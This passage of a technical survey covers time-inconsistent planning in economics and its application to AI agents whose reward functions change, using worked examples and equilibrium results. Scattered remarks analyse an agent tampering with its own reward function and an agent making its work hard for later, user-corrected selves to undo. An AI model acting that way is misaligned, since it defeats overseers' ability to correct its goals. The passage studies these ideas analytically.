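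With other utility functions, the prediction usually matters, and it can lead to more saving or less. If utility is the square root of consumption and the weights are the same, the naive consumer eats 66.7% of the stock in the first period and the sophisticated consumer eats 69.0%. The sophisticated consumer saves less because it expects a later self to divide the savings badly. If utility is $-1/c$, very low consumption in any period is extremely bad, so the sophisticated consumer saves slightly more to compensate for that bad division. It eats 41.1% in the first period, compared with 41.4% for the naive consumer.

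The path 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 has another curious property. A consumer whose tastes never changed could also have chosen it. Such a consumer would maximize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln c_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln c_2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln c_3$$

and would have no reason to revise the plan, because the last two weights are already in the ratio 2 to 1. These weights belong to particular periods rather than to distances from the present, so they satisfy Tyson's condition without being exponential. Donaldson and Selden (1981), in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, showed that the match also holds when prices differ between periods, whatever the prices and the consumer's wealth.

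Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, extended the result beyond logarithmic utility. In one of their examples, the first self's utility is $(c_1c_2)^{1/4} + \sqrt{c_1c_3}$, while the second self treats periods 2 and 3 alike. At equal prices, the first self plans to spend 50% of its wealth in the first period, then about 22% and 28%. The naive and sophisticated planners both actually spend 50%, 25% and 25%, and again a single unchanging utility function would produce the same choices. Selden and Wei call such a path "effectively consistent". They point out that other traders cannot make a consumer on such a path poorer through a series of deals, a danger for people with changing tastes in general. When both types of planner behave alike, it is also harder to infer a planner's type from its behaviour.

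### Hammond's potential addict

Strotz's consumer does nothing to bring about the change in its preferences. In an example from Hammond's 1976 paper, which Lotito retells in full, the agent's own action causes the change. A person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. There are three possible outcomes:

- In outcome $a$, the person takes the drug for as long as it is harmless and then stops.
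- In outcome $b$, the person becomes an addict and suffers serious damage to their health.
- In outcome $c$, the person never takes the drug.

At the start, the person prefers $a$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$. Taking the drug leads to a second decision, whether to stop or carry on. By then the person is addicted and prefers $b$ to $a$.

The naive person starts taking the drug to reach $a$, but keeps taking it and ends with $b$, the worst outcome by the original ranking. The sophisticated person sees that they cannot reach $a$, because their later self will not want to stop. That leaves $b$ and $c$, so they refuse the drug.

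A resolute person takes the drug and then stops, because they treat their first evaluation as binding even after their preference changes. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in 1990 for choices under risk, and Lotito applies it to Hammond's example. Precommitment would also reach $a$, but by taking the choice away from the addicted self, for example by giving a friend control of the supply. Resolute choice leaves every option open and relies on the person to stick to the plan. An AI agent could behave resolutely if its designers made it carry out its initial plan however its reward function changed.

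Hammond's example is the closest of these to an agent that can alter its own reward function. Taking the drug corresponds to an action that changes the reward parameter $\Theta_t$, as taking the short path does in the previous section's two-step example.

Hammond's own interest was in preference reversal, which he treated the same way whether time or the agent's choices caused it. Donaldson and Selden mention economic models from 1979 in which tastes depend on past consumption, so the idea that behaviour can change tastes was not confined to addiction.

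### What carries over to AI agents

The main parts of the economists' analysis, the game among selves and its solution by backward induction, apply to AI agents with little change. The sophisticated planner's interest in precommitment also applies, because an agent that expects a later self to undo its work has a reason to make that work hard to undo.

Strotz's model has no counterpart to reward function tampering, however. The discount function shifts forward with the date, whatever the consumer does. Today's self can restrict a later self's options or leave it a smaller stock, but cannot change its preferences. Strotz did suggest, outside the formal model, that parents and social pressure can teach children to discount at a constant rate, and that this training sometimes changes their tastes permanently. Other people then change the child's preferences, somewhat as a user might correct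 an agent's reward function.

The selves in Strotz's model also agree on more than an agent's selves might. They share the utility function $u$ and disagree only about how much weight to give each date, so all of them would welcome a larger stock. In the gridworld, two selves can disagree about whether a rock in the goal area is good or bad.

The standard RL agent also differs from the economists' planners in that it adds up rewards from different reward functions. The planners never need to do this, since each self compares outcomes by one set of preferences at a time. Hammond can therefore describe the addict with rankings alone, but predicting what a standard RL agent would do requires numbers on a common scale. Suppose the original function gives 5 for never taking the drug. The standard agent takes the drug if the addict's function gives 20 for continued use, and refuses if it gives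 3. Multiplying all of the addict's rewards by ten could reverse the standard agent's decision, but would not change what the naive or sophisticated planner does.

In the economic examples, the person at the gym door and the person who has not yet tried the drug both seem to have better judgement than their later selves. Strotz was cautious about comparing the selves, which he thought raised the same difficulties as comparing the welfare of different people. He offered only a practical suggestion, that people are good judges of how to divide their resources among future dates as long as none of those dates is near. For an AI agent, the earlier self may have the worse judgement, as in the 2021 gridworld, where the first reward function is the mistaken one. A precommitment that binds the later self would then preserve the mistake.

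## What counts as a solution when later selves disagree, and does one always exist?

If an agent's preferences never change, a solution to its planning problem is a policy with the highest expected total reward. When its temporal selves disagree, a policy that is best for one of them may be poor for another. The usual substitute is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game among the selves, in which no self gains by changing only its own action.

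Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, state this condition for agents whose discount weights change. Let $h$ be the history before time $t$, and let $V_t^{\pi}(h)$ be the value of following policy $\pi$ from then on, as the self at time $t$ weighs the rewards. A policy $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium if

$$V_t^{\pi^*}(h) \ge V_t^{\tilde{\pi}}(h)$$

for every time $t$, every history $h$ and every policy $\tilde{\pi}$ that differs from $\pi^*$ only at time $t$. If the reward function changes instead, the self at time $t$ scores the future with $\Theta_t$.

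The equilibrium condition covers histories that never occur under the policy, because otherwise a false prediction could support a bad choice. Suppose a person would stop taking a drug in time if they ever tried it, but their policy is to refuse the drug and to keep taking it if they have tried it. They refuse because they wrongly expect that they would keep taking it. A test limited to what actually happens would not detect this mistake, because they never try the drug. The equilibrium condition rejects the policy because a self that had tried the drug would do better by stopping.

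### Stopping for 8, hoping for 9, getting 5

Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At step 1, the agent weights the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights the two remaining rewards by 3 and 1.

| Course of action | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | not available |
| Continue, then take the early reward | 1, 3, 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 |
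| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The naive planner continues because it expects to get 9, but at step 2 it takes the early reward and ends up with 5 by its original weights. The sophisticated planner predicts this and stops to get 8. The paper's inequality for the choice at step 2 has a misprint. It applies the step-1 weights to one of the two options, which would compare 9 with 9. Using the step-2 weights for both options gives the correct comparison, 9 > 6.

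The sophisticated behaviour of the consumers in the previous section also fits a single, unchanging utility function, but Lattimore and Hutter use a variant of their example to show that no single set of discount weights can reproduce equilibrium behaviour in general. A coin toss decides whether the agent faces the original problem or a version in which the early reward at step 2 is 1 instead of 3. The equilibrium policy stops in the original problem. It continues in the changed version because the later self prefers to wait, which gives the first self its 9.

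Suppose an agent with fixed weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ did the same. Stopping is strictly best in the original version only if $4w_1 > w_1 + w_2 + 3w_3$, and continuing is strictly best in the changed version only if $w_1 + w_2 + 3w_3 > 4w_1$. These two inequalities contradict each other.

### Existence when choices are finite or continuous

In a finite problem, backward induction always finds an equilibrium, whatever the selves disagree about. *Credible Equilibria in Games with Utilities Changing During the Play* (Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler, 1992) proves an existence result for finite games with several players. The paper gives each player a separate utility function at every decision point, so a player's own actions can change what that player wants. One of its examples is a person who would enjoy watching a cult's ceremony but might be converted by it.

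Continuous choices cause trouble, as Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari pointed out in 1973. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, build on their example. An agent lives for four periods and gives current consumption a weight of 1 and all later consumption a weight of 1/2. It makes three choices:

- In period 1, it picks a number $\gamma$ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes $1-\gamma$.
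- In period 2, it consumes either 0.4 or 1. If it consumes 0.4, it is certain to consume 1 in each of the last two periods.
- If it consumed 1 in period 2, it chooses in period 3 between consuming $\gamma$ at once, with nothing in period 4, and waiting to consume 1 in period 4.

The period-3 self values waiting at 0.5, so it waits if $\gamma < 0.5$ and takes $\gamma$ if $\gamma > 0.5$. The period-2 self values the modest option at 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. Consuming 1 is worth 1.5 if the period-3 self waits, but at most 1.4 if the period-3 self takes $\gamma$. The period-2 self therefore chooses the modest option when $\gamma > 0.5$, which is what the period-1 self wants.

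For $\gamma$ above 0.5, the period-1 self gets $1-\gamma+1.2 = 2.2-\gamma$, so it wants $\gamma$ as small as possible without leading the period-3 self to wait. Values of $\gamma$ just above 0.5 give it almost 1.7, while values below 0.5 give it at most 1.6.

At exactly 0.5, the period-3 self is indifferent. Strotz's rule of choosing the best plan among those the person will follow settles a later self's tie in favour of the self just before it, so here the period-3 self waits. The period-2 self then consumes 1, and the period-1 self gets only 1.5. Under this rule the period-1 self has no best choice, because for any number above 0.5 there is a smaller one, still above 0.5, that is better.

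But an equilibrium does exist in this example. If the period-3 self takes $\gamma$ when it is indifferent, the period-2 self chooses the modest option at $\gamma = 0.5$, and the period-1 self gets exactly 1.7. No self can gain by changing its action. The failure comes from Strotz's way of settling ties. Gul and Pesendorfer show more generally that if utilities are continuous and increasing, and preferences can reverse even over small stakes, Strotz's model is well defined for at most three periods.

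Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, describe a related problem in saving games, where a later self's consumption can jump when the capital it inherits changes slightly. They write that such games typically have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. The four-period example shows that a jump alone does not rule out such an equilibrium.

In continuous time, a self that acts for a single instant has no effect on the outcome. One approach is therefore to let each self control a short interval and consider what happens as the interval shrinks to zero. An existence result for this approach covers only times close to the end of the horizon.

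Goldman (1980), in *Consistent Plans*, gave sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist among the selves of a consumer with changing tastes. Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, studied plans that depend on the past only through current quantities such as the capital stock. Such plans do not always exist, but they do over a finite horizon if production is uncertain. This is probably because uncertainty smooths out jumps in how later selves react, so a small change in saving only slightly changes the probability of each reaction.

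### Games without a last step

Backward induction needs a last step to start from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium can exist without one. Earlier work by Peleg and Yaari and by Goldman covered special cases with continuous choices, while this theorem covers any environment with discrete time steps, finitely many actions and observations, and bounded rewards. The proof has three steps:

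1. Cut the game off at step $N$ by setting all later rewards to zero. Backward induction gives an equilibrium $\pi_N$ for this shorter game.
2. Do this for every $N$. Since there are finitely many actions and observations, infinitely many of the policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ must agree on the first step. Infinitely many of those must also agree on the second step, and so on. This picks out a subsequence that converges to a limit policy $\pi$.
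3. Suppose some self could gain by changing its action in $\pi$. It could then gain almost as much in a shorter game with a late enough cut-off, because the policies agree for a long time and the rewards after that hardly matter. But each $\pi_N$ is an equilibrium of its own game, so no such gain is possible.

The last step requires distant rewards to become negligible. This is guaranteed if each self's discount weights have a finite sum. For other weights, Lattimore and Hutter assume that the expected value still to come shrinks to zero under each policy. This assumption is slightly too weak, because the proof needs a single rate of shrinking that holds for every policy.

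One of their own environments shows the gap. At each step $t$, the agent can either wait or end the game by collecting a prize of $t/(t+1)$, so the prizes are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Suppose the agent does not discount. Any given policy either collects at some point or never does, so its future reward is eventually zero.

Yet there is no equilibrium. A self that collects must expect all later selves to wait, since otherwise it would leave the prize to grow. But then the next self would also expect everyone after it to wait, so it would collect too. And if no self ever collected, the first would gain by collecting.

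### When there are several solutions

Lattimore and Hutter use the same prizes to show that an agent can have more than one equilibrium. The agent now counts only the rewards of the current step and the next one. A naive agent with this horizon would put off collecting forever. In equilibrium, a self waits if the next self will collect, because the next prize is larger, and collects if the next self will wait, because any later prize falls outside its horizon. There are exactly two equilibria, one in which the agent collects at odd steps and so takes 1/2 at step 1, and one in which it collects at even steps and so takes 2/3 at step 2.

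No self is ever indifferent here. There are two solutions because the game has no last step. If the game ended at step $N$, the last self would collect, the one before it would wait, and the pattern would alternate back to the start. There would be only one equilibrium, and it would depend on whether $N$ is odd or even. The existence proof needs a subsequence because the equilibria of these finite games switch between the two patterns as $N$ grows.

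Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose between the equilibria because it moves first, and it would pick the one that gives it 2/3. But the self at step 2 could use the same argument to wait for the 3/4 at step 3, and every later self could do the same, so the choice between equilibria is itself time-inconsistent.

In a finite episode, ties can produce several solutions. Skalse and Abate give an example that uses the discount weights from their gym example, $1/(1+t)$. An agent can take a reward of 1/2 now or move on. If it moves on, it chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 one step later. The later self values both options at 1. From the start, however, the reward of 1 after one step is worth 1/2, and the reward of 2 after two steps is worth 2/3.

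One sophisticated policy moves on and then waits for the 2. Another takes the 1/2 immediately and would choose the 1 if it ever moved on. An agent that tossed a fair coin between the two policies' actions at each decision would not be sophisticated, because it would take the 1/2 with probability 1/2 even though it would expect (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 7/12 from moving on. The set of sophisticated policies therefore need not be convex. In contrast, any mixture of ordinary optimal policies is also optimal, since they all have the same value and so does the mixture.

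Skalse and Abate restore a unique solution by requiring the agent to choose with equal probability among all actions that tie for best. They call the resulting policy canonical and prove that exactly one exists when episodes have a fixed maximum length. In the example, the later self chooses each of its two options with probability 1/2, so the first self moves on, with an expected value of 7/12.

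The tie-breaking rule is a convention, and a different one can change the planner's behaviour. In the earlier two-step example with tasks A and B, if the detour lowers reward by 3, the sophisticated planner installs the new function when the later self breaks ties in the earlier self's favour, but takes the detour when the later self chooses between tied options with equal probability.

Exact ties are rare when selves differ only in how they discount, since a slight change in the rewards breaks them. They can be much more common when an agent can alter its reward function. Once the hypothetical chess program has given itself the highest reward whatever happens on the board, it is indifferent among all its moves. Any way of playing on is a solution for this later self, including deliberately losing, which the original function would score at −1. An earlier self therefore cannot predict the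 outcome from the equilibrium condition alone.

Skalse and Abate also consider episodes with no fixed maximum length. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. It can take a reward of 1, after which it has a 99% chance of facing the same choice two steps later, or take a long path to a reward of 100. It most prefers to take the small reward a few more times and then the long path, but it would rather take the long path now than take the small reward forever.

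In this environment, every sophisticated policy that ignores the past must be random. Skalse and Abate conclude that this is true of all sophisticated policies, but if the agent counts its visits, taking the long path on every 34th visit is an equilibrium without randomness.

### Repeated naive reasoning

A naive planner can sometimes find the sophisticated solution by repeatedly correcting its predictions. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, a naive agent sees what it actually did at each point, then plans again assuming its later selves will act that way. It repeats this until its plans match its behaviour. Each round corrects at least one more step, counting from the end, so a problem with $T$ periods takes at most $T-1$ rounds.

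Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, propose a method that also works in continuous time, where there is no second-to-last step. A first-order planner stops at the first moment when stopping is better than waiting for any later stopping time. A second-order planner knows this and treats that moment as a deadline, stopping at the first moment when stopping is better than waiting for any later time up to the deadline. Higher-order planners continue in the same way.

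Jin and Yang prove that the deadlines converge to their solution if the agent's discounting shows decreasing impatience, as hyperbolic discounting does. This can fail for other preferences. In one of their examples, the deadlines are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. But if the deadline were 1, the self at time 1/2 would stop at once, so the planner would need another round even after infinitely many.

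Jin and Yang call their solution "sophisticated", but it can differ from the backward-induction solution even in a short finite problem. In one example, an agent can stop at any whole-numbered time from 0 to 5. The self at time 0 assigns a value of 4 to stopping immediately, 5 to stopping at time 1 and 2 to stopping at time 4. The selves at times 1 to 3 want to stop as late as possible, while the self at time 4 wants to stop immediately.

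With backward induction, the agent stops at time 0 because it would otherwise continue until time 4. Under Jin and Yang's solution, it waits until time 4, because the first self would do better by stopping at time 1 than at time 0, even though the self at time 1 will not stop. The first self gets 2 when it could have had 4 by stopping at time 0, so this solution is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium and keeps some of the naive planner's error.

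Jin and Yang defend their solution by pointing out that an earlier final deadline never makes the agent stop later, whereas under backward induction it can. That seems a weak reason to prefer their solution, since removing the last date also removes a self whose behaviour the earlier selves took into account.

### From discount weights to reward functions

Several of these results concern selves that differ only in discounting. The following table shows which also apply when an agent can influence its own reward function.

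| Result | How the selves may differ | Does it cover reward functions the agent can influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence in finite games (Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler) | In any way | Yes |
| Existence without a last step (Lattimore and Hutter) | Discount weights set by the date | Not as stated, but the proof carries over |
| Unique solution with equal-probability ties (Skalse and Abate) | Non-exponential discounting | Not as stated, but the proof carries over |
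| At most $T-1$ naive rounds (*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*) | In any way, when deciding whether to stop | Not as stated, but the argument carries over to finite episodes |
| Convergence of naive deadlines (Jin and Yang) | Discounting with decreasing impatience | No |

Lattimore and Hutter's proof carries over to changing reward functions because it compares policies from one self's point of view at a time, whether or not an earlier action helped determine that point of view. For the proof to hold, the history must reveal which reward function is in force, each reward function must be bounded, and the discount weights must have a finite sum.

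The results on ties and naive rounds rely on working backwards from the last step. They still hold if the reward parameter is treated as part of the state, as in the sophisticated planner's algorithm, and the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule. For the naive rounds, the agent must also find out what it would do under reward functions it has not yet had.

Jin and Yang's convergence proof depends on a property of discount functions that has no obvious counterpart for reward functions. Their agent also decides only when to stop, so nothing it does beforehand can change what its later selves want.

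### Should a rational agent play the equilibrium?

Lattimore and Hutter call equilibrium play "arguably rational" for an agent that knows exactly how its preferences will change, but they say it isn't always philosophically clear that players should follow such an equilibrium. They would rather avoid the problem by giving the agent time-consistent discount weights. That isn't possible when the changes come from a source other than discounting, such as a user who updates the reward function.

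One common objection is that today's self should show more consideration for its successors. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler reply with an example in which a young person can spend money on a holiday, worth 10 to the young self, or save it. The old self can spend the savings on travel, worth 20 to the young self and 10 to the old self, or on a good retirement home, worth 5 to the young self and 100 to the old self. The old self would choose the home, so the young self takes the holiday, which it values more than the home.

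Many people have argued that the young self should save because 100 is such a large number. One reply is that if the young self cared about the old self's comfort, its own utilities would already include this. Another is to replace the retirement home with heroin and the old self with an addict. With the same numbers, few people would still advise the young self to save.

Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler object to ordinary equilibrium among selves because it only rules out gains from a change by one self, while the selves of one person should find it easy to change course together. Suppose each of two selves gets 1 if the earlier one does nothing. If the earlier self invests and the later self looks after the investment, each gets 2. But once the investment exists, the later self can get 3 by spending it, which leaves the earlier self with 0. In equilibrium the earlier self does nothing, although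 both would be better off with the plan that gives each of them 2.

They do not count this plan as a reason to leave the equilibrium, because the later self would break it. In their account, a joint change of plan may not be credible if some selves, inside or outside the group that made the change, could then do better by departing from it and would leave members of the group worse off. They prove that solutions that survive all credible changes always exist, and that these include every "perfect equilibrium", meaning an equilibrium that is robust to small mistakes by the selves. The objection therefore rules out some weaker equilibria but leaves the backward-induction solution in place when there are no ties.

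The investment example still shows that equilibrium play can be worse for every self than another available plan. A resolute agent would carry out the joint plan and get 2 at both times. So the case for equilibrium play depends on the agent being unable to bind itself to a plan. If designers can build an agent that keeps to its plans, they have to decide whether it should, and they can't use the equilibrium condition to make that choice.

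How well equilibrium play works also depends on whether each self predicts the later ones correctly. In the prize example, a self that waits because it expects the next one to collect will be wrong if the next one is following the other equilibrium. Later selves may also plan naively, perhaps because someone has replaced the agent's planning program. Today's self then does best by responding to what those selves will actually do, and that response need not be part of any equilibrium.

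## Does foreseeing the change leave an agent better off?

Foresight clearly helps in Lattimore and Hutter's game, where the prize is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, when the agent looks only one step ahead. At step 1, a naive planner waits because it prefers 2/3 at step 2 to 1/2 now, and at step 2 it waits again because it prefers 3/4 at step 3 to 2/3 now. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects a prize.

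A sophisticated planner gets 1/2 or 2/3, depending on which of the game's two equilibria it follows. Naive planning gives every self 0, so the first self does better under either equilibrium and no later self does worse.

The moving horizon causes the trouble. An agent that discounts geometrically, with a factor of 0.9 per step, waits for the reward of 3/4 at step 3 and collects it as planned. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, so they have the same kind of moving horizon. Serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

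### How much a naive planner can lose

Lattimore and Hutter also give an upper limit on the naive planner's loss. Let $d_i^k$ be the weight that the self at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $i$, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The distance between two selves' valuations is

$$D_{k,j} = \sum_{i \ge \max(k,j)} \left|d_i^k - d_i^j\right|$$

which adds up the differences in their weights from the later self's step onwards. The bound is then

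$$V_1^{*} - V_1^{\text{naive}} \le \epsilon + D_{1,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} D_{k,k+1}$$

Here $V_1^{*}$ is the value of the first self's best plan and $V_1^{\text{naive}}$ is the value of what the agent actually does, both measured with the first self's weights. By step $t$, the first self has at most $\epsilon$ left to gain. The bound means that a naive planner cannot lose much if its valuations change little from step to step and the first self soon has little left to gain. For example, if rounding errors shift the valuation by 0.0001 per step and $t$ is 100, the loss is at most about 0.02.

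The published definition of $t$ seems mistaken, because it takes $t$ from the first self's best plan when it should use the agent's actual behaviour. Suppose a prize shrinks by 0.01 per step, from 0.99 at step 1 to 0.50 at step 50, the last step. Each self gives the present step a weight of 0.98 and every later step a weight of 1. The first self plans to collect 0.98 at step 2, so the published definition gives $t = 3$ and a bound of 0.06. But every self slightly prefers to wait one more step, so the agent ends up with 0.50 and the first self loses 0.48. Using the agent's actual behaviour gives $t = 51$ and a bound of about 1, which holds.

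Small differences can therefore add up to a large loss over a long episode. If the reward function drifts slightly at every step, as in online reward modelling, each change affects all the remaining steps, so the bound grows roughly with the square of the episode's length.

### How foresight can backfire

In *Doing It Now or Later*, the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) studied a person who must do something exactly once within a fixed number of periods. The person has a present bias of 1/2, so they count the current period's payoff in full and halve every later one.

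In one example, a person has a coupon for a single film and can use it on any of four Saturdays. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. Someone with no present bias waits for the last film. The next table shows how the two biased planners compare watching now with waiting.

| Saturday | Watching now | Waiting, as the naive planner sees it | Waiting, as the sophisticated planner sees it |
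|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13/2 = 6.5 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 13/2 = 6.5 | 8/2 = 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 13/2 = 6.5 | 13/2 = 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | not available | not available |

The naive planner waits two Saturdays, expecting to see the best film, but gives in on the third. The sophisticated planner goes on the first Saturday and sees the worst film.

The sophisticated planner reasons backward from the end. The third self would take the 8. The second self expects this and counts that 8 as 4, so it would take the 5. The first self expects that and counts the 5 as 2.5, so it takes the 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to a repeated game with a known last round, in which players who expect no cooperation at the end have no reason to cooperate earlier.

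The sophisticated planner does worse than the naive one even by its first self's valuation, which is 3 for the film it sees and 8/2 = 4 for the film the naive planner sees. The second and third selves would also prefer the naive planner's outcome, and the fourth would be indifferent.

Foresight has the opposite effect when acting requires a sacrifice. Suppose the person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday.

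| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, as the naive planner sees it | Cost of waiting, as the sophisticated planner sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5/2 = 2.5 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8/2 = 4 | 13/2 = 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 13/2 = 6.5 | 13/2 = 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | not available | not available |

The naive planner always expects to write the report the following week and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated planner puts it off only once, writing the report on the second Saturday because it knows that it would otherwise delay until the fourth. The first self values the sophisticated planner's loss at 2.5 and the naive planner's at 6.5.

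In both examples, the sophisticated planner acts earlier than the naive one because it is more pessimistic about waiting. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that it never acts later than the naive planner when there is only one task to do. Acting earlier counteracts a bias toward delay, but it makes matters worse if the bias already leads the agent to act too soon.

Either kind of planner can do far better than the other. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* considers agents that weigh the present $b$ times as much as the future, and compares their total cost or reward with every step counted equally. A sophisticated agent's total cost is at most $b$ times the lowest possible, while a naive agent's can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With rewards, a naive agent always gets at least $1/b$ of the best total, while a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially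 small share. For example, suppose $b = 2$ and a prize starts at 1 and grows by 90% at each of ten steps. The sophisticated agent takes the prize at the start, while the naive agent waits until it has grown nine times, to about 323.

### Why one later choice is not enough

Ties aside, foresight cannot make the first self worse off when only one later choice remains. The last self makes the same choice whether it is naive or sophisticated. Let $b(a)$ be what it does after the first self takes action $a$. Both planners get an outcome of the form $(a, b(a))$. The sophisticated planner picks the $a$ that maximizes $V_1(a, b(a))$, so the naive planner's action cannot give the first self more. If the last self is indifferent, a naive agent could break the tie in a way that suits the first self better.

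If the first self in the film example had foresight but its successors on the second and third Saturdays were naive, it would predict that they would wait for the third film. It would value that film at 4, so it would wait too. The harm to the first self therefore comes from its successors' foresight, which changes what they do, and not from predicting them correctly.

Even with one later choice, the sophisticated planner can do worse by other measures, such as total cost. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* gives an example with $b = 2$, where each self doubles its immediate cost. One route costs 100 now and then either 1 immediately after or 1.9 one step later. The other costs nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive agent takes the first route, expecting a total cost of 101, but then delays the last step and incurs 101.9. The sophisticated agent predicts the delay,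 so it values the first route at 200 + 1.9 = 201.9 and takes the second. Its choice is better by 0.1 in the first self's valuation, but its total cost is almost twice the naive agent's.

### When waiting ties the agent's hands

The rule that foresight hurts when rewards are immediate does not hold for every problem. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the films are worth 6, 11 and 21. With one coupon, the sophisticated planner sees the first film and the naive planner sees the second. With two coupons that the person must use on different days, the naive planner sees the first two films and the sophisticated planner sees the last two.

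The sophisticated planner knows that if it used one coupon on the first day, it would use the other on the second. If it skips the first day, it has to use its coupons on the second and third, so waiting works as a precommitment. The first self values the sophisticated planner's outcome at (11 + 21)/2 = 16 and the naive planner's at 6 + 11/2 = 11.5.

The earlier saving examples showed that foresight can raise or lower saving, depending on the utility function. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) considered utility of the form $c^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$, where a larger $\theta$ means a stronger preference for even consumption. They proved that, for any discount weights, the sophisticated planner saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive one if $\theta$ is above 1, and at most as large a share if $\theta$ is below 1.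 The dividing line, $\theta = 1$, is Pollak's logarithmic case. Foresight therefore reduces a present-biased person's undersaving in some cases and worsens it in others. Their result does not hold when future wages are uncertain or the person cannot borrow freely.

### Partial naivety

A person may know that they have a present bias but underestimate it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a person partially naive. The person multiplies later payoffs by $\beta$ but believes that their later selves will multiply them by some $\hat\beta$ between $\beta$ and 1. The person is sophisticated if $\hat\beta = \beta$ and fully naive if $\hat\beta = 1$.

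A nearly correct prediction can give an agent none of the benefit of foresight. Suppose a task's cost starts at 1 and rises by 95% with each of ten possible delays. The agent weighs present costs twice as much as future ones but believes that its later selves will weigh them only 1.9 times as much. It expects the next self to do the task, because that self would weigh acting at 1.9 times the task's cost at that point and waiting at 1.95 times. The present self weighs acting at 2 times the current cost and waiting at 1.95 times, so it waits. Every later self reasons in the same way until no delays remain, and the agent does the task at a cost of about 795. A fully sophisticated agent does it at once at a cost of 1.

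*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* shows that any agent that underestimates its bias can face exponentially growing costs. If an agent instead overestimates its bias, its cost is at most $b'$ times the lowest possible, where $b'$ is the bias it believes it has.

When rewards are immediate, an agent can benefit from slight overconfidence about its later selves. In the earlier example of the prize that grows by 90%, an agent that expects its later selves to have a bias of 1.8 believes they will wait for the last prize, so it waits too and ends up with the prize of 323. An agent that correctly expects a bias of 2 takes the prize of 1.

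Partial awareness causes further problems when the agent has several options. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person who passes up a good project because they plan to complete a better one, which they never do. Adding an option can therefore make someone procrastinate when they would otherwise have finished a task.

An agent can also foresee one of its biases and miss another. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) combines present bias with a sunk-cost bias, which makes a goal seem more valuable once the agent has put effort into it. An agent that foresees only its present bias may start a task and later abandon it, and the wasted effort can grow exponentially. An agent that correctly predicts its later choices never starts a task it will abandon.

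### Contracts that exploit naive agents

Other people can profit from a naive agent's false predictions. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) gives an example with three periods and no interest. A consumer has a total income of 1, square-root utility and a present bias of 1/2, and fully expects to have no bias later. If the first self could fix a spending plan, it would spend 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in the three periods, a plan it values at about 1.22.

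A firm can take over the consumer's income and offer 8/27 in the first period, followed by a choice:

- The first option pays nothing in the second period and 50/27 in the third.
- The second option pays 8/27 in the second period and 7/81 in the third.

The first self expects to choose the first option and values the contract at 1.22, so it is willing to sign. In the second period, the consumer's present bias makes the second option slightly more attractive, at 0.69 compared with 0.68 for the first. The consumer takes the second option, and the firm keeps about 0.32 of the income. The first self would value this outcome at about 0.96. A sophisticated consumer would foresee the switch and refuse to sign.

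If firms instead compete until they make no profit, the naive consumer ends up with the same spending as a consistent person who undervalues only the last period. In every period before the last, the consumer plans to cut back in the next period, then switches to an option that delays the cut by one more period. The last period matters less as the contract gets longer, and Gottlieb and Zhang prove that the naive consumer's loss then shrinks to zero if utility is bounded and later periods count for progressively less.

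This loss is measured by the consumer's long-run preferences, which leave out the extra weight on the present. By that measure, the sophisticated consumer still loses something, because they use the contract to lock in the first self's favourite plan, which includes a lot of immediate spending.

The loss remains even in long contracts if the consumer can sign with many firms at once, or if firms do not know how strong the present bias is. It also remains when the contract concerns effort, because the naive agent keeps postponing work. If the firm sets the terms, the naive consumer ends up worse off than without a contract, again judged by long-run preferences.

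*Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) analyses a simpler way to exploit a time-inconsistent agent. Someone promises the agent a reward for reaching a goal that it will give up on partway, and so gets some work from it without paying. This works best when the agent has a strong present bias but is otherwise patient. Akagi and Kurashima warn that such schemes may damage people's confidence and trust, and that they harm the most biased people most.

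### Better off by whose valuation?

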